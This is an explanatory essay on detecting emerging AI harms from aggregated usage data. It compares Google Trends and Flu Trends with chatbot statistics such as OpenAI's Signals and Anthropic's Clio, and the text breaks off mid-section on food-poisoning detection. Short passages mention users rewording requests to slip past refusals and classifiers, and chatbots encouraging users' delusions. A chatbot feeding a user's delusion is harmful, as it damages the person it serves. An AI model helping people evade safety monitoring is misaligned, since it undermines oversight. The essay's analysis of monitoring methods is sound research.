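# Detecting emerging AI harms from aggregated usage data, and what the record of Google Trends suggests

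## What search engines and chatbot companies record about what people want

People type questions, plans and worries into search engines, and since late 2022 many have typed them into AI chatbots too. The companies keep records of this text and can compile statistics from millions of people, such as how many searches mentioned flu this week or what share of chatbot messages asked for help with writing. Since the late 2000s, economists, epidemiologists and psychologists have used search statistics to estimate things that official surveys measure slowly or badly. AI companies now publish comparable figures for chatbots, and some also examine their own figures for harms that nobody had anticipated. The hope is that if search counts can give early notice of an epidemic, conversation counts might do the same for a new kind of fraud or a new way that chatbots hurt their users. Whether that hope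 is reasonable depends largely on how similar search and chatbot records are.

### The database of intentions

In November 2003 the technology journalist John Battelle named the record of web search "the Database of Intentions" in a blog post, *The Database of Intentions*. It included every search entered, every list of results returned, and "every path taken as a result". He called it "a place holder for the intentions of humankind". No single company held all of it, though Battelle thought that MSN, Google and Yahoo had especially large parts. In *The Database of Intentions Is Far Larger Than I Thought* (2010), he recalled that the idea had come to him in 2001, when Google released its first Zeitgeist, a list of search terms that were gaining or losing popularity.

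Battelle was both excited and uneasy about his discovery. He wrote that people could subpoena, track and exploit the record, and that it had "the potential to be abused in equally extraordinary fashion". Advertisers were already using it, and he considered the boom in paid search listings its first successful commercial use. Advertising also featured in coverage of the usage figures that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in February 2026. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) opened with what a shift towards personal use might do for the company's advertising business.

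By 2010 Battelle thought he had defined the database too narrowly. The search query, which he summarized as "What I Want", was only one field in it. Social networks, status updates and check-ins had added others, and he expected more to follow. A chatbot conversation arguably fits his original definition better than any of those, since it includes the request, the reply, and what the person asked for next.

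Hal Varian, Google's chief economist for many years, applied the phrase to forecasting. In *Nowcasting with Google Trends*, Varian (2022) argues that intentions usually come before actions, so searches may predict what people are about to do. His usual example, which also appears in his *Predicting the Present*, is that searches for "vodka" peak on Saturdays and searches for "hangover" on Sundays.

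### How Google Trends makes its index

Outsiders can't see most of Battelle's database. Google Trends, a free website, shows them one part of it, what people searched for, but not the results they got or the links they followed. Anyone can enter a term and see how its popularity has changed since 2004 in most countries, and often in a single region or city.

Trends does not give the number of searches. As Google explains on its help page, the company works from a sample, because the full record is too large to process quickly. It divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, which gives the term's query share. It then rescales the shares to run from 0 to 100, with 100 for the highest share in the range that the user has chosen:

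index = 100 × (query share in a given week) ÷ (highest query share in the range)

The psychologists Moon and Barlev (2026), in a tutorial for researchers, call the results "proportions of proportions" and point out that a day with more searches for a term can still have a lower score. Suppose that people in a region make 10 million searches in one week, and that 2,000 of them, or 0.020%, are for "flu symptoms". The following week, an election raises the total to 15 million searches, of which 2,400 are for "flu symptoms". Searches for the term have risen by a fifth, but their share of all searches has dropped to 0.016%. The first week scores 100 on the index and the second scores 80, so someone who looked only at the graph would conclude that interest in flu was fading.

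Each week's score also depends on the other weeks in the window. If the third week has 6,000 flu searches out of 15 million, a share of 0.040%, that week becomes the new 100, and the earlier weeks drop to 50 and 40 although their shares haven't changed.

Trends displays a 0 when too few people search for a term, but Google does not disclose the threshold. Moon and Barlev therefore tell researchers to treat a zero as missing data. (A term with very low interest that clears the threshold appears as "<1".) Google draws a fresh sample each day, so the zeros can also change position from one download to the next. Moon and Barlev downloaded the same series on six different days and measured how well the copies agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement averaged 0.95 for series without zeros, 0.73 for series in which up to a tenth of the points were zeros, and 0.06 for series in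 which more than half were zeros, which makes that last group close to useless. Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, and warns that a spike in a little-used term may be only noise. This matters for detecting problems early, because the words for a new problem start out as little-used terms.

Trends has one feature for people who don't know exactly what they are looking for. Below the graph for any term, it lists related searches that are rising. Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* explains that the label "breakout" marks searches that have grown by more than 5,000%, most of them new or previously very rare. But the user still has to start from a term. When Varian wrote *Predicting the Present*, 15% of each day's queries were new to Google, and nearly all of those would have been too rare for Trends to display.

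### Prompt-category statistics

The chatbot counterpart of the query share is the prompt-category statistic, the count or share of AI conversations that fall under a topic or behaviour, published without the conversations themselves. OpenAI has released such figures since February 2026 under the name Signals. According to the documentation of the first release, OpenAI takes 100,000 messages a month from personal ChatGPT accounts, and a language model follows written instructions to sort each one by topic. The seven published topics are writing, practical guidance, seeking information, technical help, multimedia, self-expression, and a category for everything else. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia reached 7.8% of messages worldwide after the company launched a new image generator in April 2026. The October update, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), covers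 usage up to September 2026 and still excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool.

None of the seven topics is a harm. OpenAI (2026) presents Signals as a way to inform decisions about jobs, training and economic policy, and the categories suit that purpose.

Signals figures can be misread in the same way as the flu example. The files in the first release give shares and rankings but no totals. They show that work-related messages fell as a share of all messages between July 2024 and December 2025. Axios described this as a steady decline in the amount of work-related messaging, but the number of such messages rose if total use grew fast enough. Likewise, if a harmful use stayed at one message in ten thousand while traffic doubled, the number of cases would double but a chart of its share would look flat.

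Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, introduced a tool for analysing conversations, since renamed Anthropic Insights, in December 2024. Its announcement, *Clio* (Anthropic, 2024), described the tool's insights as "analogous to tools like Google Trends", and the accompanying paper, also called *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), made the same comparison. The tool used a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones. In an analysis of a million conversations, it classified over 10% as web and mobile app development, over 7% as teaching and learning, and nearly 6% as business tasks. It also identified thousands of small groups, including dream interpretation and requests to count the r's in "strawberry".

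Clio and Google Trends have similar purposes. Both let someone study a crowd without reading what any one person wrote, and both withhold results for groups that are too small. Their methods differ more. A basic Trends query counts searches that contain the words its user chose, so it is fairly clear what was counted. (Trends also offers ready-made "topics", but Google does not publish which searches they include.) Clio's categories depend on a model's judgement of what a conversation was about, but the analyst does not have to supply a term. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio to find what they call "unknown unknowns", uses and risks that the company had not anticipated. This is the main reason to think that conversation data could do something that Trends does poorly.

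### A search and a conversation compared

The material differs as well as the method.

| | Web search | Chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually a few words | Anything from one message to a long exchange, often with personal detail or pasted documents |
| What comes back | Mostly a list of results | A written answer, which can be a refusal |
| Account | Optional | Usual |
| Number of providers | One company dominates | Several, with different mixes of use |
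| Who can see the aggregate | Anyone, for any term above the privacy threshold | The company; outsiders see the categories that it chooses to release |

A search for "chest pain" could come from a patient, a medical student or a novelist. A chatbot conversation on the subject will often make clear which, because it is longer. But a long conversation can also change direction, and someone then has to decide which part to count.

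Search has no close equivalent to a chatbot's refusal. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so people with harmful purposes have a reason to word their requests differently, and the classifier works from that wording. They also have a reason to be careful because authorised safety staff at Anthropic who see a suspicious group of conversations can review the individual accounts in it and take action against them. Nobody can trace a Google Trends graph back to the people whose searches it reflects.

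Google handles more than 90% of web searches worldwide, according to Moon and Barlev, so its index comes close to representing search as a whole, except in China and Russia, where other engines lead. Chatbot use is more divided among providers, so a trend on one service may be poor evidence about others. *ShareChat* (2025), a study of conversations from five chatbots, classified 63.3% of requests to Perplexity as information-seeking, compared with 34.2% of those to ChatGPT.

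The analogy with Google Trends is weakest on access. Researchers can check a suspected pattern in searches by typing in a term, but to check one in chatbot use they need a company to have published a matching category, or they must collect conversations independently. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) studied conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but still sorted much of its material by the companies' own labels, because the only population-scale descriptions of ChatGPT use rely on them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave three outside groups limited access, letting each put its own questions to about 250,000 conversations, and then released the aggregate results. The groups saw only category descriptions and percentages, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic itself wrote that data of this kind is "concentrated in a handful of labs".

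### Emerging harms, to others and to the user

An emerging harm is a harmful use or effect of AI that is new or growing and that nobody has yet set out to measure. Such harms are hard to detect because analysts don't yet have a search term to enter or a category to count. Once someone has described a harm well enough to write a classifier for it, counting it becomes ordinary monitoring.

Users intend to inflict some of these harms on other people, for example through fraud or an influence campaign. Battelle's phrase fits these cases well, because a user's request to the chatbot tends to reveal at least part of the purpose. Anthropic gives "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails" as an example of a group title that would lead its safety staff to look further. But the purpose may not be clear from any one conversation. In September 2024 the company found a network of automated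 accounts producing spam to manipulate search rankings. No single conversation broke its rules, and the company could detect the network only from the similarity across accounts.

Other harms affect the user, who may come to depend on a chatbot or find that it feeds a delusion. In September 2025 The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reported rising concern about people who developed potentially harmful thoughts after long hours with chatbots, and noted that the US Federal Trade Commission had just ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots. Hardly anyone intends to become dependent or deluded, so the record seldom contains such an intention.

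Aggregated text can reveal harm to the person typing if that person has noticed it. Moon and Barlev show that US searches about sore eyes jumped in the week of the solar eclipse of 8 April 2024, most of all in places near its path. People had looked at the sun, their eyes hurt, and they looked up the symptom. Searches would not reveal a delusion in the same way, because someone who recognised it as a delusion would already be partly free of it.

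The published categories make such cases even harder to find. According to The Nightly, OpenAI's researchers put conversations about relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of the total, and called that use "fairly small". The figure includes all personal conversations, helpful or not, and Signals merges the category into "self-expression", along with greetings, games and role-play. Many of the people at risk would not be counted there anyway. Someone who has become convinced, with a chatbot's encouragement, that they have discovered a new law of physics may spend weeks asking for help with the equations. A classifier that sorts messages by topic would correctly file these under technical help.

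## Why aggregated searches are thought to be honest

People who use a search engine usually can't find what they want by asking for something else. Someone worried about a lump in her neck learns nothing useful from searching for sprained ankles. Much of the research on search data relies on this incentive to search honestly.

In *The Future of Prediction*, Wu and Brynjolfsson (2015) forecast American house sales from Google searches. They described search as often a more "honest signal" of people's interests (a phrase they credit to Pentland) than a survey answer or a market transaction, because it involves "no bargaining, gaming, or strategic signaling". To get a lower price, a buyer may hide from an estate agent how much she likes a house, but if she hid her tastes from a search engine, she would only see the wrong houses.

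### Searches compared with surveys

Surveys offer no such reward for accuracy. *Everybody lies* (Stephens-Davidowitz, 2017) gives several examples of inaccurate answers. A 1950 paper compared Denver residents' survey answers with official records and found that large numbers had exaggerated their voting and their gifts to charity, even though the survey was anonymous. In a more recent survey of University of Maryland graduates, fewer than 2% reported a grade average below 2.5, when about 11% had one. About 44% said they had given money to the university in the past year, but about 28% had.

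Stephens-Davidowitz, a data scientist who once worked at Google, argues that people become more truthful as the setting becomes less personal. They admit more in an internet survey than on the phone, and more on the phone than face to face. A Google search is even less personal, since the person is online, probably alone, and not answering anyone's questions. He calls sources of this kind a "digital truth serum".

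Stephens-Davidowitz (2014), in *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate*, reports that more American searches included the word "porn" than the word "weather", while only about 20% of Americans told a large national survey that they had watched a pornographic film in the past year. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because a small number of people could have made most of the searches. But they suggest that people type things into Google that they would not tell an interviewer.

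Moon and Barlev make the same case to psychologists and describe a situation in which surveys may be worthless. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, polls in Russia reported uniform support for the Kremlin and high satisfaction with life, but researchers studying Google searches found signs of widespread dissent, financial stress and falling well-being. Moon and Barlev still recommend "healthy skepticism" and using other evidence where possible.

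The argument that searches are honest has at least two weaknesses. People searching alone can still be observed, and someone who shares Battelle's worry about subpoenas may decide not to search at all. People also deceive themselves, which Stephens-Davidowitz himself lists among the reasons surveys fail. (At one company, more than 40% of the engineers placed themselves in the top 5%.) Search avoids some of this because it doesn't ask people to rate themselves, but people seldom search about a problem they don't recognise, as with the delusions described earlier.

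Honesty alone would make searches a good record of the present, but forecasting with them also relies on Varian's point that intentions come before actions. He thinks most searches lead quickly to an action, such as an impulse purchase, but that people planning to buy a house or a car, or to holiday in Hawaii, may start searching months ahead. *Online search behavior and consumer intent* (Heikkinen and Heimonen, 2025), a Bank of Finland discussion paper, describes a sequence in which an economic shock catches people's attention, they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know, they search to fill it, and their spending changes afterwards.

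On this account, a search is evidence that someone intends to do something and lacks some of the knowledge they need to do it. People who already have that knowledge have little need to search, so an experienced burglar leaves less evidence in search data than a beginner.

### Five conditions for a reliable count

Even if every search were honest, the total could still mislead. To get from a count of searches to a statement about a population, a researcher needs five conditions to hold:

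1. Searchers gain only by asking for what they want.
2. Individual errors are independent of one another, so they average out.
3. The people who search resemble the population of interest.
4. The measuring tool stays the same.
5. An outside benchmark exists, meaning an independent measure of the same thing.

The evidence that errors average out is quite good. When Stephens-Davidowitz checked, the most common search containing "God" was for the video game *God of War*, and many believers never search for God at all. Yet the search rate for "God" explained 65% of the variation between US states in the share of people who believe in God. The search rate for "gun" explained 62% of the variation in gun ownership, although the top search was for the website The Smoking Gun. He argues that if a group is more likely than others to use a term, then with millions of searches, the term's share of all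 searches in an area is a good proxy for the group's size there.

Showing that searchers resemble the population is harder. In 2007 nearly 70% of Americans had internet access at home, and Google's users were somewhat more likely than other people to be affluent. Wu and Brynjolfsson could cite a survey in which 90% of home buyers had used the internet to look for a home, but few topics have such a figure. Jonathan Mellon, quoted in the online notes *Google trends*, compared unvalidated search data to a large set of surveys with no description of the sample or the weighting.

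Stability depends on both the tool that researchers use and the search engine behind it. Simon van Norden, an economist, objected that the historical values in Google Trends change over time, so nobody can replicate a study exactly. Varian, one of whose papers van Norden had used as the example, replied in *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?* Heikkinen and Heimonen averaged data downloaded on 15 different days to deal with differences between samples. That reduces sampling error, but it can't correct for changes in Google's methods or in the words that people use. To deal with changing vocabulary, Varian suggests using Google's ready-made categories, such as "real estate", because exact queries may die out but the categories probably won't. Researchers then have to trust Google to keep the categories consistent.

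Search data is most attractive where other measures are bad, as in wartime Russia, but bad measures are also poor benchmarks for checking the search data. Heikkinen and Heimonen could compare their search-based estimates with official figures for consumer confidence and spending, so they knew when the estimates were wrong.

### The arithmetic of a count

A short formula shows how these conditions fit together. Let p be the share of people who really have some purpose or problem, and let q be the share whose searches match the term that the researcher counts. The expression rate, a, is the share of people with the purpose who make a matching search. The false-match rate, b, is the share of people without the purpose who make one anyway. Then:

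q = a·p + b·(1 − p)

A researcher who knows a and b can work backwards from the count to the true share:

p = (q − b) ÷ (a − b)

This treats each person as one unit, but a real query share counts searches, so people who search a lot have more weight. If a and b are equal, the second formula fails, because people with the purpose are just as likely as everyone else to make the search, so the count provides no information about them.

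Suppose that 1,000 people in a region of a million (0.1%) have a certain rare illness. In a given month, 60% of them search for its name, and so do 0.2% of everyone else, out of curiosity or for coursework. That makes 600 patients and 1,998 other people, so q, the share of the population that searches, is about 0.26%. More than three-quarters of the people who search don't have the illness.

| Per million people | Patients | Patients counted | Others counted | Total counted | q |
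|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (a = 0.6, b = 0.2%) | 1,000 | 600 | 1,998 | 2,598 | 0.26% |
| Patients double | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,996 | 3,196 | 0.32% |
| Patients double, a halves to 0.3 | 2,000 | 600 | 1,996 | 2,596 | 0.26% |
| News raises b to 0.3% | 1,000 | 600 | 2,997 | 3,597 | 0.36% |

If the number of patients doubles and nothing else changes, the count rises by 23%. But if half of the patients who would have searched also switch to asking a chatbot, the expression rate halves and the count stays the same. An analyst still using the old rates would estimate that 0.1% of the population had the illness, when the true figure was 0.2%.

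Now suppose that the number of patients stays the same, but a famous singer announces that she has the illness, and curiosity raises b from 0.2% to 0.3%. The count rises by about 38%, more than it did when the number of patients doubled. If the analyst still used the old rates, she would conclude that 0.27% of people had the illness, nearly three times the true figure.

More data would not help in either case. In a sample of one million people, chance typically moves a count of 2,598 by about 51, or 2%. In a sample of a hundred million, chance would move the corresponding count by only about 0.2%. Aggregation reduces this kind of error because people's odd searches are unrelated. But the singer's announcement reaches everybody at once, so it adds 38% however large the sample is.

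Averaging also requires a large number of searches. AAP FactCheck's *Bondi attacker search data is static, not a conspiracy* examines a Google Trends graph with spikes in searches for the attacker's name. Hardly anyone had been searching for the name, so the spikes may have been only the random noise Google adds to protect privacy.

If a and b in the formula are constant, q rises in a straight line as p rises, starting at b when p is zero, with a slope of a − b. A researcher with official figures for p in several places or months can use them as a benchmark, fitting the line to obtain both rates. Google Trends gives an index instead of q itself, but the fitted line also accounts for the unknown scale. The fit describes only the period the official figures cover, so researchers need new official figures to detect any later change in a or b.

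The searches for "God" worked even though some were for the game *God of War*, because a comparison between states only needs b to be roughly the same in every state, even if b is large. A comparison over time needs b to be the same every month, which is harder to believe when the topic gets into the news.

### Curiosity, and searches for other people

Stephens-Davidowitz's 2014 study used searches containing a racial slur to measure prejudice in different parts of the United States, so he had to consider how much a and b vary. He first had to keep b low. Google counts the spelling common in rap lyrics as a separate word, so he could exclude most searches for songs. About a quarter of the remaining searches also included the word "jokes", and those led to sites that mocked Black people.

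Stephens-Davidowitz then had to keep the event he was studying from affecting his measure. In 2008, when Barack Obama ran for president, about 5% of searches with the slur also included the word "Obama", up from almost none in 2007. Searches for the slur also jumped after Hurricane Katrina and on election day in 2008. He therefore used only searches from 2004 to 2007. This choice barely affected the ranking of states, since their search rates before and after the start of 2008 had a correlation of 0.94. His precaution suits a study of lasting differences between places, but someone watching for a new problem can't take it, because they need data from the most recent weeks, including those in which journalists have just started to write about the problem.

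People also make the same search for opposite reasons. Wu and Brynjolfsson point out that housing searches can come from buyers, whose interest tends to push prices up, or from owners thinking of selling, which may push prices down. They suggest this is one reason searches predicted the number of sales better than they predicted prices. Some searches match a term only by accident. *Google trends* gives the example of "jobs", which also matches searches for Steve Jobs.

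Searches on behalf of other people are a less serious problem than they seem. A strict count of ill people would treat a father who looks up his daughter's fever as a false match, since he isn't ill himself. But he searches because she is ill, and such searches become more common when more people are ill, so b rises along with p and strengthens the signal. Google deliberately used this effect in the spring of 2020. According to Varian, it ran a survey that asked people whether they knew of anyone in their community with a fever and a cough, instead of asking only about their own households. At its peak the survey received more than 1.2 million answers a day.

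Search engines also influence what people search for. After a user types a few letters, they suggest ways to complete the query, drawn largely from what other people have typed. Hiemstra (2020), in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, describes a feedback loop in which users pick an offensive suggestion because it confuses or stuns them, and the search engine records their choice as interest and keeps showing the suggestion to others. In 2016 Google announced that it had removed "are Jews evil" from its suggestions. Hiemstra cites Stephens-Davidowitz's finding that people made about 10% fewer such searches in the following 12 months than in the 12 months before.

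Comparing one year with the next can't prove that the suggestion caused the difference, since interest could have fallen for other reasons. If the suggestion did cause it, roughly one search in ten had come from people who would not have typed the question without a prompt. The other nine still support the argument that searches are honest. But a company can move a count by a tenth in a year by changing its suggestions, even if public beliefs stay the same, and outside researchers may not know when it has done so.

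### Paid manipulation

People who search out of curiosity aren't trying to deceive anyone, but some searchers are, because suggestions depend on earlier searches and a business can profit from appearing in them. In their 2018 paper *Game of Missuggestions*, Wang, Mi and colleagues investigated the companies that sell placement in suggestions. The team collected 114 million suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo and used a classifier to look for signs of manipulation, such as an obscure brand name in a suggestion for a general query. The classifier flagged 383,000 suggestions, which made up 0.48% of those from Google, 0.37% from Bing and 0.2% from Yahoo. Among topics, the flagged share was highest for loans, at just over 4%.

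These figures are estimates. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on only 150 suggestions they knew to be manipulated and 300 they considered legitimate, and they acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify the rest without the search companies' records. The percentages are also shares of suggestions, so they don't measure what share of all searches is fake.

The researchers have more direct evidence on methods, because they talked to the sellers and bought from one. American firms' prices ranged from $370 a month to a flat fee of $2,500. Some services paid people in different places to search by hand. One Chinese tool ran searches automatically in its customers' browsers, and customers earned points by promoting one another's phrases. Another Chinese service gave customers a script for their websites that made visitors unknowingly send searches to Chinese search engines. Wang and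 colleagues found the script on about 10,000 sites.

The researchers then paid an American firm to promote a phrase of their own. The firm told its workers to search for the phrase on Google, click through to the researchers' website, and click another link there. The site recorded an average of 5.4 visits a day, from 102 computers in 78 locations. Within a month the phrase was first in the list of suggestions.

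Fake searches raise b in the formula, and a few are enough to matter when the term is rare. In the rare illness example, 999 extra matches per million people were enough for a 38% rise. The simplest defence is to ignore repeated searches from the same person, but this doesn't work against a crowd of paid searchers.

Wang and colleagues tested autocomplete, not Google Trends, and a false suggestion doesn't prove a false trend. Google removes repeated searches from Trends, filters out most irregular activity, and leaves out searches made by its own AI features. But it admits that in rare cases it deliberately keeps suspicious searches in the data, because removing them would show the people responsible that they had been caught. That may be sensible as security, but it means a researcher can download a series containing searches that Google believes are fake.

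Few people had a reason to fake a Trends series when only economists and epidemiologists looked at it. In 2014, researchers who had examined Google's flu-tracking service saw no sign that anyone had manipulated its estimates, but they expected manipulation to become more tempting as such monitoring improved. They noted that political campaigns and companies already tried to get their candidates and products trending on Twitter because they knew journalists were watching.

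Since then, people have started to bet on the counts. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with fraud over bets on which people would top Google's list of searches for 2025. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he made $1.2 million on the prediction market Polymarket by looking up the answer in company data. Nobody has accused him of faking searches, but a bettor without access to Google's data could try to change the ranking that way. Something similar seems to have happened with music. The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) reports that Spotify removed 500,000 fraudulent plays of one song from its US chart after a public outcry over unusual bets on Kalshi, another prediction market. The song fell from first place to fourth, and the singer appears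 to have had nothing to do with the fraudulent plays.

Wu and Brynjolfsson argue that forecasts of slow-moving things, such as the housing market, are less vulnerable to manipulation, because a burst of false activity tends to die down soon after people discover it. A forecaster of house sales can wait it out. But someone looking for the first signs of a new fraud has only a few weeks of data on a rarely used term, and a fake burst of searches could look exactly like those signs.

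## What search data has predicted and where it has failed

House sales are a good test of search data because the National Association of Realtors, a trade body for American estate agents, publishes the number of existing homes sold in each state every quarter. From 2005 to 2011 it also published forecasts, so Wu and Brynjolfsson could compare their search-based predictions with both the recorded sales and the association's own forecasts.

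### House sales

They combined the sales figures with a government index of house prices and with Google Trends scores for several ready-made property categories. Of these, "real estate agencies" turned out to be the most useful for looking a quarter ahead. Without its controls for population, season and place, their forecasting model was:

sales next quarter = α + β₁ × (sales last quarter) + β₂ × (prices last quarter) + β₃ × (searches this quarter) + β₄ × (searches last quarter) + β₅ × (searches two quarters ago)

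The formula's newest official figures are a quarter older than its newest search figures, because housing statistics come out late and search statistics are available almost at once. Wu and Brynjolfsson used data from 2006 to 2008 to choose and fit the model, then forecast sales from 2009 to September 2011.

On average, the forecasts of future home sales in individual states missed by 17.2%. The same model without search data missed by 18.5%, so adding searches reduced the error by about 7%. For sales in the current quarter, the reduction was only 2.3%. Wu and Brynjolfsson suggest that searches help more with predicting future sales because moving house is slow. In 2011, the average American home took ten months to sell. The improvement came mostly from states with many sales, and adding searches made no difference in states with few.

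Their best-known result is a larger improvement, 23.6% over the realtors' forecasts. Nationally, over ten quarters, the model's average error was 8.4% and the realtors' was 11.0%. But the realtors were a weak benchmark. They forecast too many sales in 20 of the 22 quarters from 2006 to 2011, a period that included a major housing bust, and a model without search data might also have beaten them. The 7% better reflects what the searches added, a modest gain on a forecast that was already possible without them.

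### Racist searches and the vote for Obama

No agency counts prejudiced people, so Stephens-Davidowitz tested his measure by looking for an effect that prejudice ought to have. He compared each area's rate of searches for the racial slur with Barack Obama's share of the vote, after allowing for the share that John Kerry, the previous Democratic candidate, won there in 2004. Obama did worse relative to Kerry in areas with higher search rates. Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that prejudice reduced Obama's share of the national vote in 2008 by about four percentage points. Moon and Barlev recall that most commentators had concluded from national polls that race made little difference.

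The New Republic's *Study* disputes the estimate. The Democrats had been losing ground in the South and Appalachia since long before Obama ran, and Appalachia was also where people made the most racist searches. The article argues that many liberal candidates would have produced a similar map. Controlling for Kerry's vote accounts for the decline up to 2004, but not for any further decline that would have happened with a white candidate. So the searches may be a good measure of prejudice even if the estimate of lost votes is too high. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has an independent count of the votes Obama lost to prejudice. The search analysis also gave no early warning, since it came out years after the election, although the searches dated from before it.

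### How Google built Flu Trends

Flu had a much better benchmark. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from clinics on the share of patients with a flu-like illness. These figures come out one to two weeks late, so in November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends to estimate them within about a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, explained the method. They took weekly counts of the 50 million most common search queries in the United States, measured how closely each one followed the CDC's figures between 2003 and 2007, and kept the 45 that did so best. They then related the share of all searches that matched those queries, Q, to the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, V:

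log(V ÷ (1 − V)) = β₀ + β₁ × log(Q ÷ (1 − Q))

Once the team had estimated β₀ and β₁, they could use the current week's searches to estimate that week's flu level. Like any estimate with fixed rates, this one would be accurate only as long as people, whether ill or not, kept searching in the same way.

The team had only 1,152 CDC data points to match against 50 million candidate queries. If just one unrelated query in 100,000 happened to rise and fall with flu over those years, the candidates would include 500 such queries. The team did find some and removed them by hand. Searches about high school basketball, for example, followed flu closely because the season runs through the winter. But this worked only for queries that looked unrelated to flu. A query about bronchitis might also have followed the winter more than the flu, and it would have looked sensible on the list.

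Statisticians call this problem overfitting, and the developers had tested for it. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), who worked at Google and the CDC, report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that the team held back one flu season while building the model, then found that the model matched that season about as well as the others. This test was weaker than it looked because every season in the data was an ordinary winter outbreak, so a model that had partly learned to detect winter would have passed.

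### The missed pandemic of 2009

In the spring of 2009 a new virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread from Mexico to the United States, and Google Flu Trends barely detected it. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with the official figures for ten flu seasons. It measured how much of the illness above the normal level for the time of year appeared in Google's estimates.

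| | Official peak (share of doctor visits) | Google's peak | Google's excess ÷ official excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, original model | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009, revised model | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012–13, revised model | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.68 |

Google's estimates captured about 3% of the excess illness in the first wave. The failure was worst in New York City, where flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits while Google's estimate for New York State never rose above 1.4%. The city's figures came from a computerised system that collected hospital data daily, with a lag of about a day. Where the outbreak was most obvious, Google's estimates were therefore no faster than the existing system, and they missed the rise in illness that system recorded.

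Cook and colleagues traced much of the error to the choice of queries. Searches about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, made up 48% of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than Google would have expected from the amount of illness. The virus had also arrived in spring, when ill people may use different search terms than in winter. The benchmark also shifted slightly, because worried people went to the doctor with mild symptoms they would normally have treated at home.

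In September 2009, Google released a revised model that used about 160 queries instead of about 40 and gave far more weight to the symptoms of flu itself. It matched the pandemic's first wave with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.29 for the original, but Google had used data from that wave to build it. Google also replaced its earlier published estimates with the revised model's, so anyone who downloaded the series afterwards would have seen a system that appeared to detect the pandemic as it began.

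### The overestimates of 2011 to 2013

The revised model later failed in the opposite direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. It estimated the peak in the winter of 2012–13 at 10.6% of doctor visits, when the true figure was 6.1%, and placed it three weeks late.

Many people blamed heavy news coverage of that winter's flu, which may have led healthy people to search for it. This probably explains some of the error, but not two years of it, and the same model had already worked well enough during the frightening headlines of autumn 2009. Researchers who re-examined the service in 2014 thought that Google's changes to its search engine were a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google started suggesting related searches, so someone who looked up flu might see a suggestion to look up flu treatments. In February 2012 it began to list possible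 diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors.

The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because Google never published its list of queries and outsiders had to guess at them using another Google tool. Still, it fits the timing better than news coverage does. It also means Google was changing the behaviour it was measuring, for ordinary commercial reasons, while the model treated that behaviour as a fixed response to illness.

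Later accounts often confuse the two failures. *Forecasting and nowcasting*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes Flu Trends as greatly overestimating flu in 2009 because frightened people searched more. It cites Cook and colleagues and Olson and colleagues, but both found an underestimate. Moon and Barlev give a similar account of swine flu but date it to 2013. People may remember news-driven curiosity as the cause of the 2009 error because it is the best-known weakness of search data, although the error had nearly the opposite explanation.

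### A simple forecast beat Flu Trends

The CDC's figures are late, but flu doesn't change much in two weeks, so they are still quite a good guide to the present. A 2014 re-examination of Flu Trends compared it with a forecast based only on the CDC's earlier figures and the usual seasonal pattern. On weeks not used to fit the models, the mean absolute error (the average size of the misses in either direction) was 0.486 for Flu Trends and 0.311 for the simple forecast. Even CDC figures that were three weeks old gave better estimates than Flu Trends did.

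Search data was still useful. When the researchers combined Google's estimates with the CDC's figures and corrected for Google's recent errors, the mean absolute error fell to 0.232, about a quarter lower than with the CDC's figures alone. The correction worked because an estimate that was too high one week was likely to be too high the next, so anyone could have adjusted for the error by comparing Google's estimates with the CDC's latest figures.

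The original tests had shown few signs of these problems. Olson and colleagues found that the original model explained 91% of the week-to-week variation in national flu during the years Google had used to build it, but 64% once it was running live. For New York, the share fell from 89% to 3%. Google stopped publishing new estimates in 2015 but kept supplying data to some research partners (Tran, Andel and colleagues, 2017, *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates*).

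### Searches and unsafe restaurants

Flu Trends estimated something that doctors were already reporting. Working out which restaurant is making people ill is closer to finding a new harm. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (Sadilek, Caty and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that Google developed to do this and tested with the health departments of Las Vegas and Chicago. The system used the search records and location histories of individuals who had agreed to share their location with Google, which Google Trends doesn't offer.

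The system first had to identify searches about food poisoning. The words alone are a poor guide, because a search for "diarhea" doesn't show the cause, or whether the person searching is the one who is ill. The researchers trained a classifier that also used the results Google had returned. Its examples of relevant searches were ones that had led people to spend time on web pages about food poisoning. The researchers then compared its output on 15,000 queries with the judgments of three doctors and three people without medical training. Given a relevant and an irrelevant query, it scored the relevant one higher about 85% of the time.

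Next, the system looked up which restaurants these people had visited in the three days before they searched, and calculated the share of each restaurant's visitors who had later searched for food poisoning. Flu Trends had counted searches, but this system counted people, so a medical student who made fifty searches before an exam could count only once.

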